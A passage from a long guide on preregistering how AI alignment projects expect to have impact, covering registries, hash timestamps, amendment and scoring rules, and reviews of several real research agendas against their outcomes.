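| Public registry | The date of the entry and of each later version | Everyone, at once or after a delay | Register only its most promising projects |
| Journal that accepts papers on their design | The date when reviewers approved the plan | Editors and reviewers, then everyone | Withdraw the paper if the result is disappointing |

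For most teams, a general registry is the easiest choice. The largest in the social sciences is on the Open Science Framework (OSF), a website where researchers in any field can store their plans and data. The registry has over 100,000 public registrations, according to Vaccaro's *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026). EGAP, a network of researchers who study governance and politics, now recommends OSF in place of its own registry, partly because OSF accepts any type of study. Users can attach files, so a team could upload a statement of its route to impact even though the form's questions are about samples and analyses.

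Like funders, registries can close. To protect against this, OSF gives each entry a permanent identifier and keeps copies with the Internet Archive, according to the Center for Open Science's *Surpassing 100000 registrations on OSF*. Funders and research communities can also set up their own branded sections of the site, according to the Center's *OSF Registries*. An alignment funder could therefore set up a registry with questions about users, deadlines and probabilities without building its own site.

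A registry entry proves when a team lodged its statement, which may be well after the work began. *Research Registries*, by Abrams, Libgober and List, found that over 90% of randomised trials in economics are never registered, and that only half of the rest are registered before the intervention starts. Readers should compare the entry's date with the project's start date.

### How a hash proves a date

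A hash function is a public calculation that turns any file into a short string of characters. A widely used one, SHA-256, always produces 64 characters, and the smallest change to the file gives a completely different result. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. The only known way to recover the text from its hash is to guess the text and check whether the hashes match.

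The sycophancy team could use a hash like this:

1. The team saves the finished statement with a long random string at the end. Without that string, someone who knew most of the wording could try every likely probability and developer's name until the hash matched.
2. It calculates the file's hash, which takes a fraction of a second.
3. It sends only the hash to a timestamping service, which records it in the Bitcoin blockchain, a public ledger of payments with copies on thousands of computers. The service may combine many people's hashes into one first, in which case it gives the team a short proof that links the two.
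4. The team keeps the exact file and the proof, with backups. If anyone saves the file with one extra space, the hash will no longer match.
5. Later, the team publishes the file. Anyone can calculate its hash, find the matching record and read the date.

SHA-256 has 2<sup>256</sup> possible results, or about 10<sup>77</sup>. To write a different statement with the same hash, the team would have to try roughly that many texts. To change the date, it would have to rewrite the ledger from that point on and outpace the combined computing power of everyone who maintains it. A match between the text's hash and the recorded one is therefore very strong evidence that the text existed by the recorded date.

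A matching hash does not show who wrote the text, because anyone with a copy could have computed it. If authorship matters, the team can sign the file with a cryptographic key or ask a trustworthy witness to sign it.

A timestamped hash also doesn't show that the team lodged no rival statements. Three yes-or-no predictions have eight possible combinations of outcomes, so a dishonest team could write a statement for each combination, timestamp all eight hashes and reveal only the one that turned out to be completely right. This would be harder if the team had to post every hash under its own name on a page where readers could count them.

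Even honest teams may not bother to reveal a statement that failed. Suppose 100 teams each publish the hash of a statement about a route with a 6% chance of success, and only the successful ones publish the text. Readers would see about six statements, all correct. A hash works best when the team needs secrecy and has promised someone, such as its funder, to reveal the text on a fixed date.

### Two community registries

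People close to the alignment field have tried to set up their own registries. One came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. In a forum post called *Anti Publication Bias Registry*, a member named Giles invited others to record experiments before they knew the results. The registry was meant to counter publication bias, which arises when researchers publish the studies that worked and leave out the rest. Giles used a wiki so that people could adapt their designs as they went along, while the edit history showed any blatant rewriting. But Giles could only ask them not to cheat in subtler ways, such as adding a statistical test because the data seemed to favour it.

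The replies mention two entries. One was about greetings for new members on Facebook, and a reader could not tell whether it compared different greetings or how the experimenters would decide who received which. The other was a neural network for predicting earthquakes. It had already failed once, and its creator was thinking of reviving it. One person doubted that the registry would get much use. Another wondered why it covered only experiments, when members were also making risky decisions, such as starting companies, and could learn from how those turned out.

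The Project Registration Database took that broader view. It was for people who had met through LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, and had since scattered to other websites. They could register community projects and organisations as well as experiments, preferably "before they implode and no one wants to write about them at all". The database hashed each entry and sent the hash to the Bitcoin blockchain through a service called OriginStamp. This guarded against the database's own administrator altering an entry in someone's favour. To check an entry, a reader hashed the page's source text and looked for a Bitcoin timestamp within about a day of the stated date. Adding the timestamps took only a few days' work.

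The database's creators hoped that registering a project would bring it help and recruits, but few people seem to have been persuaded. The creators kept a list of 25 projects in the same community, and only two were marked as preregistered. These were the database itself and a dictionary of the community's jargon, both run by the same person. The list is a snapshot, so the final number may have been higher, and some of the other projects had started before the database existed.

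Nobody could require teams to use either registry, and a team that ignored them lost nothing. By contrast, registration of medical trials took off when leading journals refused to consider unregistered ones.

### Aaron Scher's proposal

Aaron Scher considered a registry specifically for AI safety in *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*. Researchers would submit a plan before running an experiment, ideally to a registry linked to a journal that promised to publish the result whatever it was. Others could then avoid repeating ideas that had already failed. Scher also thought that automated researchers might one day combine thousands of small negative results, too many for a person to read, to forecast how AI systems will behave.

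Scher then listed the drawbacks. A failed experiment reveals almost nothing about the idea if it was done badly, so someone competent would have to review submissions and might have better things to do. The registry would miss private work. Writing up a negative result takes time, and researchers may not think it worthwhile if their colleagues don't respect the journal. A visible list of projects might lead people to copy each other's projects, although it might also stop them from all trying the same bad idea first. The registry would need many researchers to take part.

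Scher concluded that the proposal "doesn't seem like a very good idea", given its costs and chances of success. Scher suggested cheaper options, such as small grants for writing up negative results or public support for the practice from high-status researchers.

Most of these burdens come from running a journal or writing up experiments. A two-page statement of a route to impact needs no expert review when the team lodges it, and it is useful to the team's own funder even if nobody else registers one. The need for many participants is a stronger objection to a field-wide registry. For example, a registry could eventually show how often AI developers adopt outside tests, but if only the most confident teams used it, the figure would probably be too high.

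### What the Alignment Journal decided

Some journals offer *registered reports*, which give researchers a strong reason to lodge a plan. At BMC Biology, reviewers assess the importance of the question, the feasibility of the method and the planned analysis before anyone collects data. If they approve, the journal commits to publishing the article as long as the researchers complete the study successfully. The researchers then have much less reason to hide a negative result.

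The Alignment Journal, a new journal for the field, could have adopted this format. After its organisers announced it in 2026, a reader asked whether it would accept papers on the basis of their experimental set-up. One organiser replied that the editorial board would decide, but that the feature was probably a low priority given the resources it would require. The organiser expected publication bias to affect the journal's mostly theoretical papers less than it affects experimental psychology, and compared the idea to preregistering numerical work in mathematics. The organiser asked to hear from anyone who thought alignment research had a serious problem with publication bias.

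This is a fair answer for theory, since a proof is valid whether or not anyone predicted it. But theorists can be just as wrong as experimenters about who will use their work.

The Alignment Journal's later announcements did not add registered reports. Its planned features, open policy questions and September 2026 acceptance criteria do not include acceptance on design. The journal does welcome negative results under those criteria, including impossibility theorems and failed attempts at formalisation if the author can explain the failure. Editors will reject some kinds of paper without review, such as benchmarks, evaluations of AI models without a theoretical or conceptual advance, and essays on research agendas that lack a strong technical or conceptual contribution. A paper on the sycophancy test would probably be among them. The journal opened to all submissions in October and soon listed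 four papers under review.

The organisers of *The Alignment Journal* also doubted that an academic journal could judge a paper's long-term impact on the wider world with much certainty. That is a good reason not to select papers by their predicted impact, but a registry doesn't have to make that judgement because it only stores the prediction until someone can check it. The organisers have published a theory of change for the journal in the journal itself (MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues, 2026).

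Other AI venues are no more demanding. None required preregistration of experiments when *Reproducibility* (2025) recommended it. Researchers in other fields report that preregistration can cause stress and lengthen projects, but overall they still recommend it.

Teams can now register the experimental part of a project on forms designed for AI research. Researchers using Vaccaro's template must give exact model versions, the full wording of prompts and the rules for discarding responses. To show why these details matter, Vaccaro simulated 2,430 versions of an experiment on whether language models' estimates drift towards a number they have just been shown. The effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative depending on the version, so a researcher who tried many versions and reported one could have supported almost any conclusion. The sycophancy team could register its experiment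 this way, but would still need a separate statement about who will use the test.

### Dangerous findings and company secrets

An *information hazard* is harm that could follow from making true information public. Scher worried that a registry might draw attention to dangerous research. Leaving that research out might not help, because a newcomer could spot the gap and fill it. Scher suspected that this argument was too broad, since it would count against any clear overview of the field. A more practical worry was that researchers might feel obliged to publish a dangerous result because they had registered the study. If they published nothing, their silence might suggest that they had found something dangerous.

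Suppose the sycophancy team suspects that a certain style of conversation can get almost any model to approve a plan for a cyberattack. The team could lodge two versions of its statement. In the public version, it would say only that the project studies conversations that weaken a model's objections, and it would include the hash of the full version. A trusted reader would hold the full version and could later confirm that nobody had changed it. In the public version, the team should also promise to report whether each step of the route happened, while reserving the right to withhold its methods.

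For less sensitive work, it is enough to delay publishing the statement. De Gruyter Brill's *COGL Registered Reports Guidelines* let authors keep a registered plan private until they submit the final manuscript. For a route to impact, a fixed release date is safer, because a team that gives up may never submit anything. The sycophancy team could choose the end of month 30, its last deadline. Authors at the journal Collabra: Psychology also agree that the journal may publish a short summary of their study if they withdraw the paper after their plan is accepted. Funders could ask for the same right when a team abandons a project.

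AI developers have commercial secrets to protect as well. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) point out that outsiders routinely lack the materials needed to check published safety claims about the most capable models. They want NeurIPS to set reproducibility standards for papers that make such claims. Publishing a hash of its predictions would let a company's alignment team commit to them without revealing them to competitors. But readers would still have to take the company's word for whether the team's research had changed how it trained a model.

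A better arrangement would be to give the statement to an outside reviewer under a confidentiality agreement. The reviewer would see the internal evidence at the end and publish only which predictions came true. The agreement should also allow the reviewer to say publicly if the company refused to provide the evidence.

### Rules for amendments

A registered statement needs rules for changing it, because no team can foresee how a year of research will go. Each amendment should state its date, the reason for it, and what the team already knew when it made the change. Moving a deadline from month 24 to month 30 is reasonable if a developer has postponed a release, but less so if all five developers have already declined to run the test.

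The original route, its probabilities and its resolution criteria should stay in force. AMPPS, a psychology journal, has a similar rule for registered reports. After it provisionally accepts a plan, authors may not change the substance of the introduction, which contains their aims and hypotheses. If the sycophancy team learns in month 9 that a government agency wants its test, it can add a new route with its own date and probability, but it cannot replace the route through developers. Once the team knows the outcome of a prediction, it should report that outcome and no longer amend the prediction.

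Some changes need no amendment because the team planned for them. Vaccaro's template lets researchers register a rule for what they will do at the next stage. For example, if a model gets fewer than 20% of the pilot questions right, they will give it more context, and if it gets more than 90% right, they will switch to harder questions. The team's stop conditions work the same way.

Vaccaro also asks researchers to disclose what they tried before registering, because they may have explored widely and then registered only the version that worked. An alignment team should similarly disclose who it has already talked to. If a developer's staff have promised to run the sycophancy test, correctly predicting that they will run it is poor evidence of foresight.

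A team may also revise its probabilities as it learns more. If only the last estimate counted, a team could wait until the day before the deadline, enter 1% or 99%, and look like an excellent forecaster. The original estimate should therefore always receive its own score. A reviewer can also average the scores over time, to reward a team that notices bad news early. Suppose that the team gives a 30% chance that a developer will run the test, lowers this to 5% after 20 of the 24 months, and no developer runs it. The two estimates have Brier scores of 0.09 and 0.0025, so the average over time is:

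(20 × 0.09 + 4 × 0.0025) / 24 ≈ 0.075

At the end, the team should list every departure from the statement, including any it never recorded as an amendment. *PREP-Eval v1.0*, a protocol for registering evaluations of AI systems, calls for this list in the final report.

### Whether registration changes what researchers report

The best-known evidence that registration matters, cited by Nosek and colleagues, is that a smaller share of clinical trials had positive results after researchers were required to register the main outcome in advance. Kaplan and Irvin's *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015) examined 55 large trials of heart disease treatments, all funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with two of the 25 published later. Medical practice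 and reporting standards also changed over those decades, so registration may explain only part of the fall.

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens found a similar gap in psychology in *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021). Researchers reported support for their first hypothesis in 96% of 152 ordinary papers and 44% of 71 registered reports. The two groups may not be comparable, since many of the registered reports repeated earlier studies, and researchers may prefer the format for hypotheses they doubt.

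Registering a plan does not guarantee that researchers follow it. *Comparing Dream to Reality* (Claesen, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) checked 27 preregistered studies in a leading psychology journal against what had been registered and found that only two had followed their plans exactly. Of the others, one disclosed all its deviations and nine disclosed none. Readers could discover undisclosed deviations only by comparing the paper with the plan themselves.

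These figures don't carry over directly to routes to impact. They measure how often researchers report a positive result from a study they ran and measured themselves. The developer decides whether to run the sycophancy test, and the team may never find out. A fall in positive results is also harder to interpret for routes. In the heart trials, the fall suggested that earlier investigators had chosen their outcomes after seeing the data. Nobody has counted how often alignment teams report that their projects had the intended impact, so there is no earlier figure to compare with. And a team that gives its direct route a 6% chance is already predicting failure, so a failure doesn't show that registration made its report more honest.

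Medical journals threatened to reject unregistered trials, and registered reports come with a promise of publication. Neither incentive applies to an alignment team that registers its route on OSF. The entry will still be there if the route fails, but someone has to go back and read it.

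## Public research agendas compared with what followed

Alignment researchers rarely register a route to impact, but some publish a dated agenda explaining how their work should make AI safer, and a few later report how it went. Such an agenda serves as an informal registration, because readers' comments and copies make it hard to change unnoticed. The four agendas below come from two individual researchers, a government agency and a team at a large AI developer. They probably look better than most, since researchers who have dropped an agenda have little reason to write yearly updates on it.

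### John Wentworth's plan

In *The Plan*, a December 2021 post, John Wentworth described a route whose main steps were to clear up basic confusions about what an agent is and then build an AI that correctly learns human values and acts on them. He gave this a better than 50% chance of working in time, and guessed that AI with general human-level ability (AGI) was 10 to 15 years away.

Most of the early work was on abstraction. A box of gas contains a vast number of molecules, but after a short time only its energy, its volume and the number of molecules help a person or a machine predict what it will do. Wentworth suspects that many everyday concepts, such as trees, are summaries of this kind, and that very different minds will therefore arrive at the same ones. A method for computing these "natural abstractions" might let researchers look inside an AI and find its concept of a tree, or eventually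 of human values.

The post gave timeframes for two expectations. Wentworth hoped to have efficient algorithms for extracting abstractions ready to demonstrate in the first half of 2022, after which engineers would apply them to interpretability. Wentworth also expected that within about five years, alignment researchers, who did not yet know which questions to ask, would have a general roadmap and a set of tools. The plan depended heavily on this second expectation, but Wentworth hedged it by adding that other people might not adopt the new approach.

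Wentworth planned to stop looking for deeper understanding if AGI seemed only 18 to 24 months away, and then to build the best system that existing knowledge allowed.

A year later, in *The Plan* (2022), Wentworth reported that the algorithms "basically didn't happen". An attempt to compute abstractions in the Game of Life, a simple simulation of cells that switch on and off, had failed. A more limited attempt on a network that generates images had gone well. Wentworth had spent much of the year on conferences and training newcomers.

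Wentworth still thought the plan was going "pretty well", and perhaps slightly faster than a private 2021 estimate that it would take eight years. The original post had not mentioned that estimate, and Wentworth's new figure of seven years remaining was a gut feeling. It may have been an honest one, but outsiders could check only the public milestone, which Wentworth had missed.

In the 2022 update, Wentworth also made a new forecast, giving a 40% chance that the field would converge on decoding the internal language of neural networks within one to two years. By the end of 2024, Wentworth had largely given up hope that the field would soon settle on a shared approach, and put the chance of a good outcome below 50%. If the convergence is judged not to have happened, the forecast's Brier score is 0.16, better than the 0.25 a 50% forecast would have received. But Wentworth didn't score the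 forecast, and it arguably came partly true, because interpretability had grown a great deal by then.

Vague standards of success caused trouble in the experiments too. In late 2023 and early 2024, Wentworth and a colleague, David Lorell, spent three to four months trying to turn the theory into an image editor that would let people change meaningful parts of a picture. In *The Plan* (2024), Wentworth called this "a pretty major mistake", because the editor did not work very well and the attempt taught them little. When a reader asked how this fitted with the successful image experiment of 2022, Wentworth replied that the two had succeeded to about the same degree. The earlier experiment used a very small network, and he had been satisfied with moving anything in the picture in a natural way, but by 2024 the aim was to move one person's head. Readers would not have needed to ask if Wentworth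 had defined "working" in writing in 2022.

Wentworth and Lorell estimated in 2024 that they would have to be three to four times as productive to feel roughly on track. Two years earlier, Wentworth had described the same plan as on schedule. Part of the difference is that Wentworth no longer expected much help from the rest of the field.

In *The Plan* (2025), Wentworth announced another change, moving the main focus away from natural latents, the mathematics of when a summary captures everything the parts of a system have in common. Wentworth still considered this a major advance, but the priority was now a "very exploratory" search for the next one. The update lists the open questions in some detail but gives no date for answering any of them. Wentworth intended to stay with this kind of research until very late, even if AGI was close, and no longer gave a number of months at which to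 switch.

One commenter objected that Wentworth did not seem to be making much progress for someone who, a year earlier, had thought a three- to fourfold speed-up would be enough. The commenter compared the approach to a mistake Francis Bacon saw in Aristotle's followers, who jumped from a few examples to a theory of everything that was probably too simple to be useful. The commenter admitted to not having followed the research closely since mid-2024, and asked for evidence that it would help anyone give an AI the right goals. A second critic thought at least 10,000 people had contributed as much as Wentworth to the understanding of concepts. The first commenter thought this went much too far and ranked Wentworth among the best thinkers on alignment. The discussion then turned to whether a small edit could redirect an AI's goals, without settling whether the research was on schedule.

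Wentworth's plan has become harder to check over time. In *The Plan* (2023), Wentworth presented it as one of many ways that things might go well, and aimed the research at obstacles common to most of them. As a result, the daily work did not have to change when Wentworth began to consider goals other than learning human values, such as an AI that accepts correction. But a critic can no longer refute the plan by showing that one route has failed. They would have to test the claim that abstraction is the obstacle most routes share, and Wentworth has not set a test for it.

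Wentworth allowed five years for the field to find its roadmap. That period ends in December 2026, about when the next update is due.

### Steven Byrnes's yearly reviews

Steven Byrnes works on the possibility that someone will build an AI that learns roughly the way a human brain does. In *My AGI safety research* (2024), he explained how blog posts about neuroscience might make such an AI safer. Its code will have a place for a reward function, the formula that determines what the AI finds rewarding. He expects the researchers building it to try obvious formulas at first and switch the AI off whenever it misbehaves, until this becomes too dangerous. If they notice in time, they may search the literature for a better formula, and Byrnes wants them to find one.

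This names a user and a decision more clearly than most grant applications do. But the user does not exist yet, so nobody can ask whether the posts helped.

The route also depends on how AI develops. Byrnes guesses that systems like today's language models will stop improving before they reach AGI, and that brain-like ones will then take over. Byrnes conceded at the end of 2024 that this levelling-off had not happened, and said much the same a year later, after more rapid progress. Byrnes has not said by when language models should have levelled off, so no amount of progress short of AGI would count against the guess. A second argument for the work, which does not depend on the guess, is that nobody knows what form AGI will take and very few people are preparing for a brain-like one.

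The reviews are more useful for checking how Byrnes spent the year. In 2024, after many dead ends, Byrnes arrived at a sketch of how social instincts such as compassion might work in the brain. Byrnes planned to pause neuroscience in 2025, work out what the sketch implied for safe AGI, and then probably return to neuroscience. In the next review, dated 11 December 2025, Byrnes reported following the plan but making much slower progress. Byrnes had been considering two general approaches to alignment since at least 2022, and now thought both had severe and possibly unsolvable problems. Byrnes had also abandoned a piece about a world with several competing AGIs, having collected many notes but remained confused.

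These admissions are useful, but they mostly concern work that was under Byrnes's own control, like the deliverables in a grant agreement. The plan for 2025 gave a rough date for only one product, a peer-reviewed paper for a neuroscience journal that Byrnes would "probably" write in the spring. The next review describes a different product, a 200-page PDF of older blog posts on a preprint server. Byrnes organised that review by theme rather than by the items in the old plan, so readers have to match the two themselves. They cannot do this for 2023, because Byrnes skipped that year's review.

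For 2026, Byrnes planned to solve the alignment problem for brain-like AGI, prove that it has no solution, or make progress towards either. Almost any year of competent work would meet that goal. Byrnes also wanted to answer two narrower questions: how an AGI with something like human social instincts would behave, and whether desires that a developer gives an AI would survive as it learned new concepts. These will be better tests, because a reader of the next review can at least see whether Byrnes has answered them.

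One reader of the 2024 review doubted that Byrnes would find a description of human motives exact enough to build into an AI, but still considered the research worthwhile because it could connect brain science to the mathematical theory of agents and make that theory broad enough to include people. If the reader is right, the work will help by an indirect route that Byrnes's account leaves out, and someone who checked only the stated route would miss it.

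### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds ambitious research, has put £59 million into a programme called Safeguarded AI. Its first director, David Dalrymple, proposed in *Safeguarded AI* (2024) building a "gatekeeper" for AI systems. The gatekeeper would use a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, such as an electricity grid, and would let an AI control that part only if there was a proof that the chance of serious harm stayed below an agreed limit.

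Dalrymple's theory of change extended well beyond grids, to how the most powerful AI would be used. A successful demonstration would persuade scientists that AI with numerical safety guarantees was practical. Governments and companies would then see that they could wait for the safe version without giving up too much, and they would agree to use the most powerful AI only inside such safeguards. Using a simple model from game theory, Dalrymple estimated that they would have to believe the safe path needed less than 15 years of research and would deliver more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI along the way. Dalrymple put current beliefs at about 30 years and 3%, and hoped the programme would change them to 13 years and 6%.

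In the account of the model, Dalrymple does not explain whose beliefs these figures describe or how anyone would measure them, so they are harder to check than they look. ARIA could have surveyed AI researchers and officials in 2024 and asked the same questions at the end.

The goals for the programme's three technical areas were more useful, because Dalrymple paired each with a sceptical claim that it had to defeat:

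| Area in 2024 | Claim to defeat | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding | Nobody can state mathematically what it means for a system to be safe in the real world | A tool with which experts who are not mathematicians can write such statements |
| Machine learning | An AI that provably meets such a statement could not compete economically | A controller, tested in simulation, that has proven safety limits and outperforms ordinary ones |
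| Applications | Nobody would use such an AI even if it existed | An organisation that keeps one in everyday use |

ARIA recorded its early changes well. Dalrymple's revised version of the thesis opens with a list of what changed since February 2024 and why. For example, critics worried that the tools might not suit real users, so ARIA brought forward its first call for applied projects.

ARIA later made a larger change by cancelling its competition for a team to lead the machine-learning area. The call for applicants (ARIA, 2025) had set a deadline of 1 October 2025 and planned for the work to run from early 2026 to the end of 2027. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview from that November, Dalrymple said that every leading AI model of the past year had been more capable than expected, that measurements by the evaluator METR showed the same trend, and that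 general-purpose models would soon be able to do much of what the specialist team was supposed to develop. Dalrymple told colleagues that ARIA would probably end up choosing none of the applicants. The agency's technology chief suggested stopping immediately, and the chief executive agreed.

The decision seems sensible, but Dalrymple admitted that stopping so close to the deadline had not seemed like an option until a colleague raised it. With a stop condition, ARIA would have considered it earlier. For example, ARIA could have said in 2024 that it would reconsider the machine-learning area if general-purpose models passed a certain score on METR's measure before the call opened. Applicants would then have known the risk before they spent time on proposals.

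ARIA next changed the applications area, dropping a planned second round of projects on physical systems such as grids and supply chains in favour of cybersecurity. It explained on its *Safeguarded AI* page that AI had advanced faster than it had projected, which had falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". Projects from the first round would continue to their planned end.

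By May 2026 the programme had a new director and a new thesis. In *Safeguarded AI*, Nora Ammann (2026) reported that ARIA had moved the £18 million for machine learning into tools for checking software and other systems mathematically. Ammann also wrote that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient. This changed the route to impact, because the demonstrations were now supposed to lead mainly to secure software and infrastructure that can withstand dangerous AI, rather than to an agreement to restrain it, as planned in 2024.

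Dalrymple wanted to show that an AI with proven safety limits could outperform ordinary systems. ARIA cancelled the area before choosing a team to try this, so a reviewer should not count the cancellation as a failure of the original idea. It does not show whether the sceptics were right.

Ammann expects the programme to produce verified systems that people can use, leave behind free tools that others can build on, and change what experts believe is possible. Only the first of these effects is likely to be measurable before the programme finishes at the end of 2027. One of the two tracks in the applications call that closed in July 2026 was for adversarial evaluation, so the call at least included a test that the work could fail. Ammann also intends to keep revising what counts as ambitious as AI improves. That is reasonable when the technology is changing this fast, but it would let ARIA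 call almost any result a success unless it dates each new target and keeps the old ones visible.

The old versions are still available. ARIA still lists the cancelled call on its website and gives a "strategic pivot" as the reason for cancelling it. Readers may misread the old versions because "Technical Area 2" meant machine learning in 2024 and now means applications, a change Ammann explains in an appendix.

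The difference between the economic targets in the versions may be smaller than it looks, because one is a total and the other is a yearly amount. In 2024 Dalrymple wanted a demonstration in a field where full use would be worth billions of pounds in total, in today's money. In 2026 Ammann asked for hundreds of millions a year. A steady £200 million a year is worth about £4 billion today if future income is discounted at 5% a year.

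### Google DeepMind and sparse autoencoders

*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists interpretability among Google DeepMind's safety teams. Neel Nanda, who collected the 19 arguments for interpretability in 2022, leads the company's work on the inner mechanisms of language models. For a time, much of that work was on sparse autoencoders. A language model spreads each concept over many artificial neurons, and each neuron takes part in many concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network meant to separate the concepts. It is trained to represent the model's activity at any moment as a combination of a few items from a very long list, and researchers hope that each item corresponds to one concept, such as a city or a tone of voice.

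In 2024 the team released hundreds of these tools for the company's openly available Gemma 2 models. The accompanying paper, *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), listed problems that other researchers might use them to study. One was whether sparse autoencoders could do better than fair alternatives on real tasks, such as detecting attempts to get round a model's safeguards. The paper gave no date or probability for this, but it named a use and called for a fair comparison, which could show that the tools were no better than the alternatives.

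The team ran such a comparison itself and published the results in March 2025 as *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025). The task was to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including disguised requests unlike those in the training data. The alternative to sparse autoencoders was a linear probe, a very simple classifier trained on labelled examples of the model's internal activity. The probe did almost perfectly, even on the unfamiliar requests. Classifiers that used a single item from the sparse autoencoder's list could not fit the training examples. Those that used about 20 items did well on familiar requests but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the sparse autoencoders on chat data closed only about half of the gap with the probe.

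The team decided to give basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority and suggested that the field had invested too much in them, though it did not call them useless. A probe can only find concepts that researchers already know to look for and have labelled examples of, whereas a sparse autoencoder might reveal one that nobody thought to look for. Detecting harmful requests suits probes, so the result is weaker evidence about whether sparse autoencoders can discover unknown concepts. It is still strong evidence against the hope the team tested, especially because the team had built and released many sparse autoencoders and had good reason to want them to succeed.

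In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues described a wider change of agenda in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely. It would instead choose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI, try simple methods first, and measure progress on "proxy tasks", practical tests that stand in for the real goal. The company had not abandoned sparse autoencoders, and released a new set for its Gemma 3 models the same month.

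*Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) found that existing probes often failed when requests became much longer, and proposed designs that handled long requests better. The company used the findings in probes that monitor Gemini, its main AI model, for misuse. Interpretability research had therefore reached a product directly, but through probes, the simple method the team had used as a baseline for comparison. A reviewer could correctly record a success when judging whether interpretability had been useful at all, and a failure on the task the team tested when judging the uses proposed for sparse autoencoders in 2024.

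### What made an agenda easy to check

| Agenda | A claim that readers could check | Result | How readers learned of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wentworth | Algorithms ready to demonstrate by mid-2022 | Missed | A new post each year, with the old ones left in place |
| Byrnes | Work on the big picture of safe AGI in 2025 | Done | A yearly review, except for 2023 |
| ARIA | An organisation keeps a safeguarded AI in everyday use | Open until the end of 2027, with a new focus on cybersecurity | Numbered versions of the thesis, with reasons |
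| Google DeepMind | Sparse autoencoders beat fair alternatives on real tasks | Lost to a simple probe at detecting harmful requests | Research posts explaining the decision |

A deadline was most useful when the prediction was specific. Wentworth could report in one sentence that the algorithms did not yet exist. The prediction about the whole field also had a deadline and mattered more to the plan, but Wentworth had not defined what would count as a roadmap, and so could only report a loss of hope.

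Naming an intended user helped only if someone could observe that user. Byrnes's intended users don't exist yet and may never exist, so his readers will have to wait. Google DeepMind's researchers work for the developer they want to influence, so they can find out whether Gemini uses their probes. The hypothetical sycophancy team falls between these two cases, because its users exist but may not reply to its emails.

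None of the four agendas included a probability for each step of its route, so readers can see that plans changed but can't tell whether the changes reflect poor judgement. If Dalrymple had given a 40% chance in 2024 that general-purpose models would make the machine-learning team unnecessary, cancelling the competition would look like the result of a known risk. If the figure had been 2%, the cancellation would look like the result of a serious misjudgement of how fast AI was moving, and readers would have reason to doubt the programme's later forecasts too.

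The most informative check was the comparison with a simpler method, because it could give an unfavorable result within months and did not depend on anyone outside the team. The sycophancy team could add a similar check to its statement, for example by predicting that by month 6 its test will find flattery that a developer would miss by just asking another AI model whether each reply is flattering. If the simpler method does equally well, developers have no reason to run the team's test, and the team will know this a year and a half before its deadline for getting a developer to run it.

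## Reviewing the project when it ends

A *post-project review* compares what happened with the registered statement. The sycophancy team needs two, one in month 12, when its grant runs out, and one in month 30, when its last deadline passes. The first comes too early to check most of the route, but if the team waited until month 30, people would have changed jobs and forgotten why they made their decisions. The team should put both dates in the statement, because if it could choose them later, it could wait for good news or stop looking as soon as some arrived.

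The team should use the first review to save evidence about the later steps. It should hand over a list of everyone who received the test, its contacts at each developer, and any reasons developers gave for turning the test down. The funder should set aside a day or two of pay for the second review when the project starts, because the project will have no budget by month 30.

### Who decides, and on what evidence

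The team knows the project best but also has the most to gain from a favorable verdict. Open Philanthropy's staff had a similar conflict of interest when they scored their own forecasts. It is better for the team to collect the evidence and for the outsider named in the statement to decide whether that evidence meets each criterion. The outsider should decide before seeing the team's probabilities or reading its account of the project, since either could influence the decision. The team can then reply in writing, but the reply doesn't change the decision.

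| Registered prediction | Evidence that counts | Evidence that does not |
|---|---|---|
| The team builds a valid test by month 12 | Agreement with human raters on at least 80% of conversations that the team did not use to build the test | The team's own opinion that the test works |
| A developer runs it by month 24 | The developer's report on the model, or an email from its staff | A trial on a few conversations |
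| The developer changes its training because of the result by month 30 | Confirmation from the developer that the result was a reason | A new model that happens to flatter less |
| Another group uses it by month 30 | Published results from running the test, with no shared author | A paper that only cites the test |

The reviewer should write to all five developers named in the statement, including those that have ignored the team, and list the ones that don't answer. A developer that doesn't answer counts as a miss under the team's criterion, but the review should still describe the result as "no confirmation", because the developer may have run the test privately.

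### Four possible findings

The reviewer should record a finding for each route instead of one verdict for the whole project. A route worked as stated if every step happened by its deadline. If a step failed, the review should name it. A verdict of "the project had no impact" could describe a test that didn't work or a good test that developers ignored, and a funder would respond to these very differently.

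"Too early to tell" is a valid finding only before a prediction's deadline. Otherwise, a team could give that answer forever. In month 12 it applies to three of the four predictions, and in month 30 to none of them. If a developer adopts the test in month 40, the team can add a dated note to the review, but the prediction remains false.

A project may also produce benefits by a route it didn't register. The reviewer should list these separately, with the date and evidence for each, and leave them unscored because they don't show that the team foresaw them. They may still be the project's best results, and a funder can reasonably count them when deciding whether it spent its money well. The reviewer should look just as hard for unregistered harms, such as a company using the test to make its model more flattering.

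If the team added a route in an amendment, the reviewer should score it separately, from the date of the amendment.

### Scoring the invented project

Suppose a developer's employee tries a draft of the team's test in month 7, so the team has not met its stop condition and keeps pursuing the direct route. The team publishes a valid test in month 11, but no developer runs the finished test before a release. In month 22 another research group publishes a test-based comparison of ways to reduce flattery. In month 26 an AI developer hires one of the team's members.

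The reviewer scores the four predictions at their unconditional probabilities, meaning the chances that the team gave them before any step had happened:

| Registered prediction | Probability | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid test | 0.70 | 1 | 0.0900 |
| A developer runs it | 0.21 | 0 | 0.0441 |
| The developer changes its training because of the result | 0.063 | 0 | 0.0040 |
| Another group uses it | 0.35 | 1 | 0.4225 |

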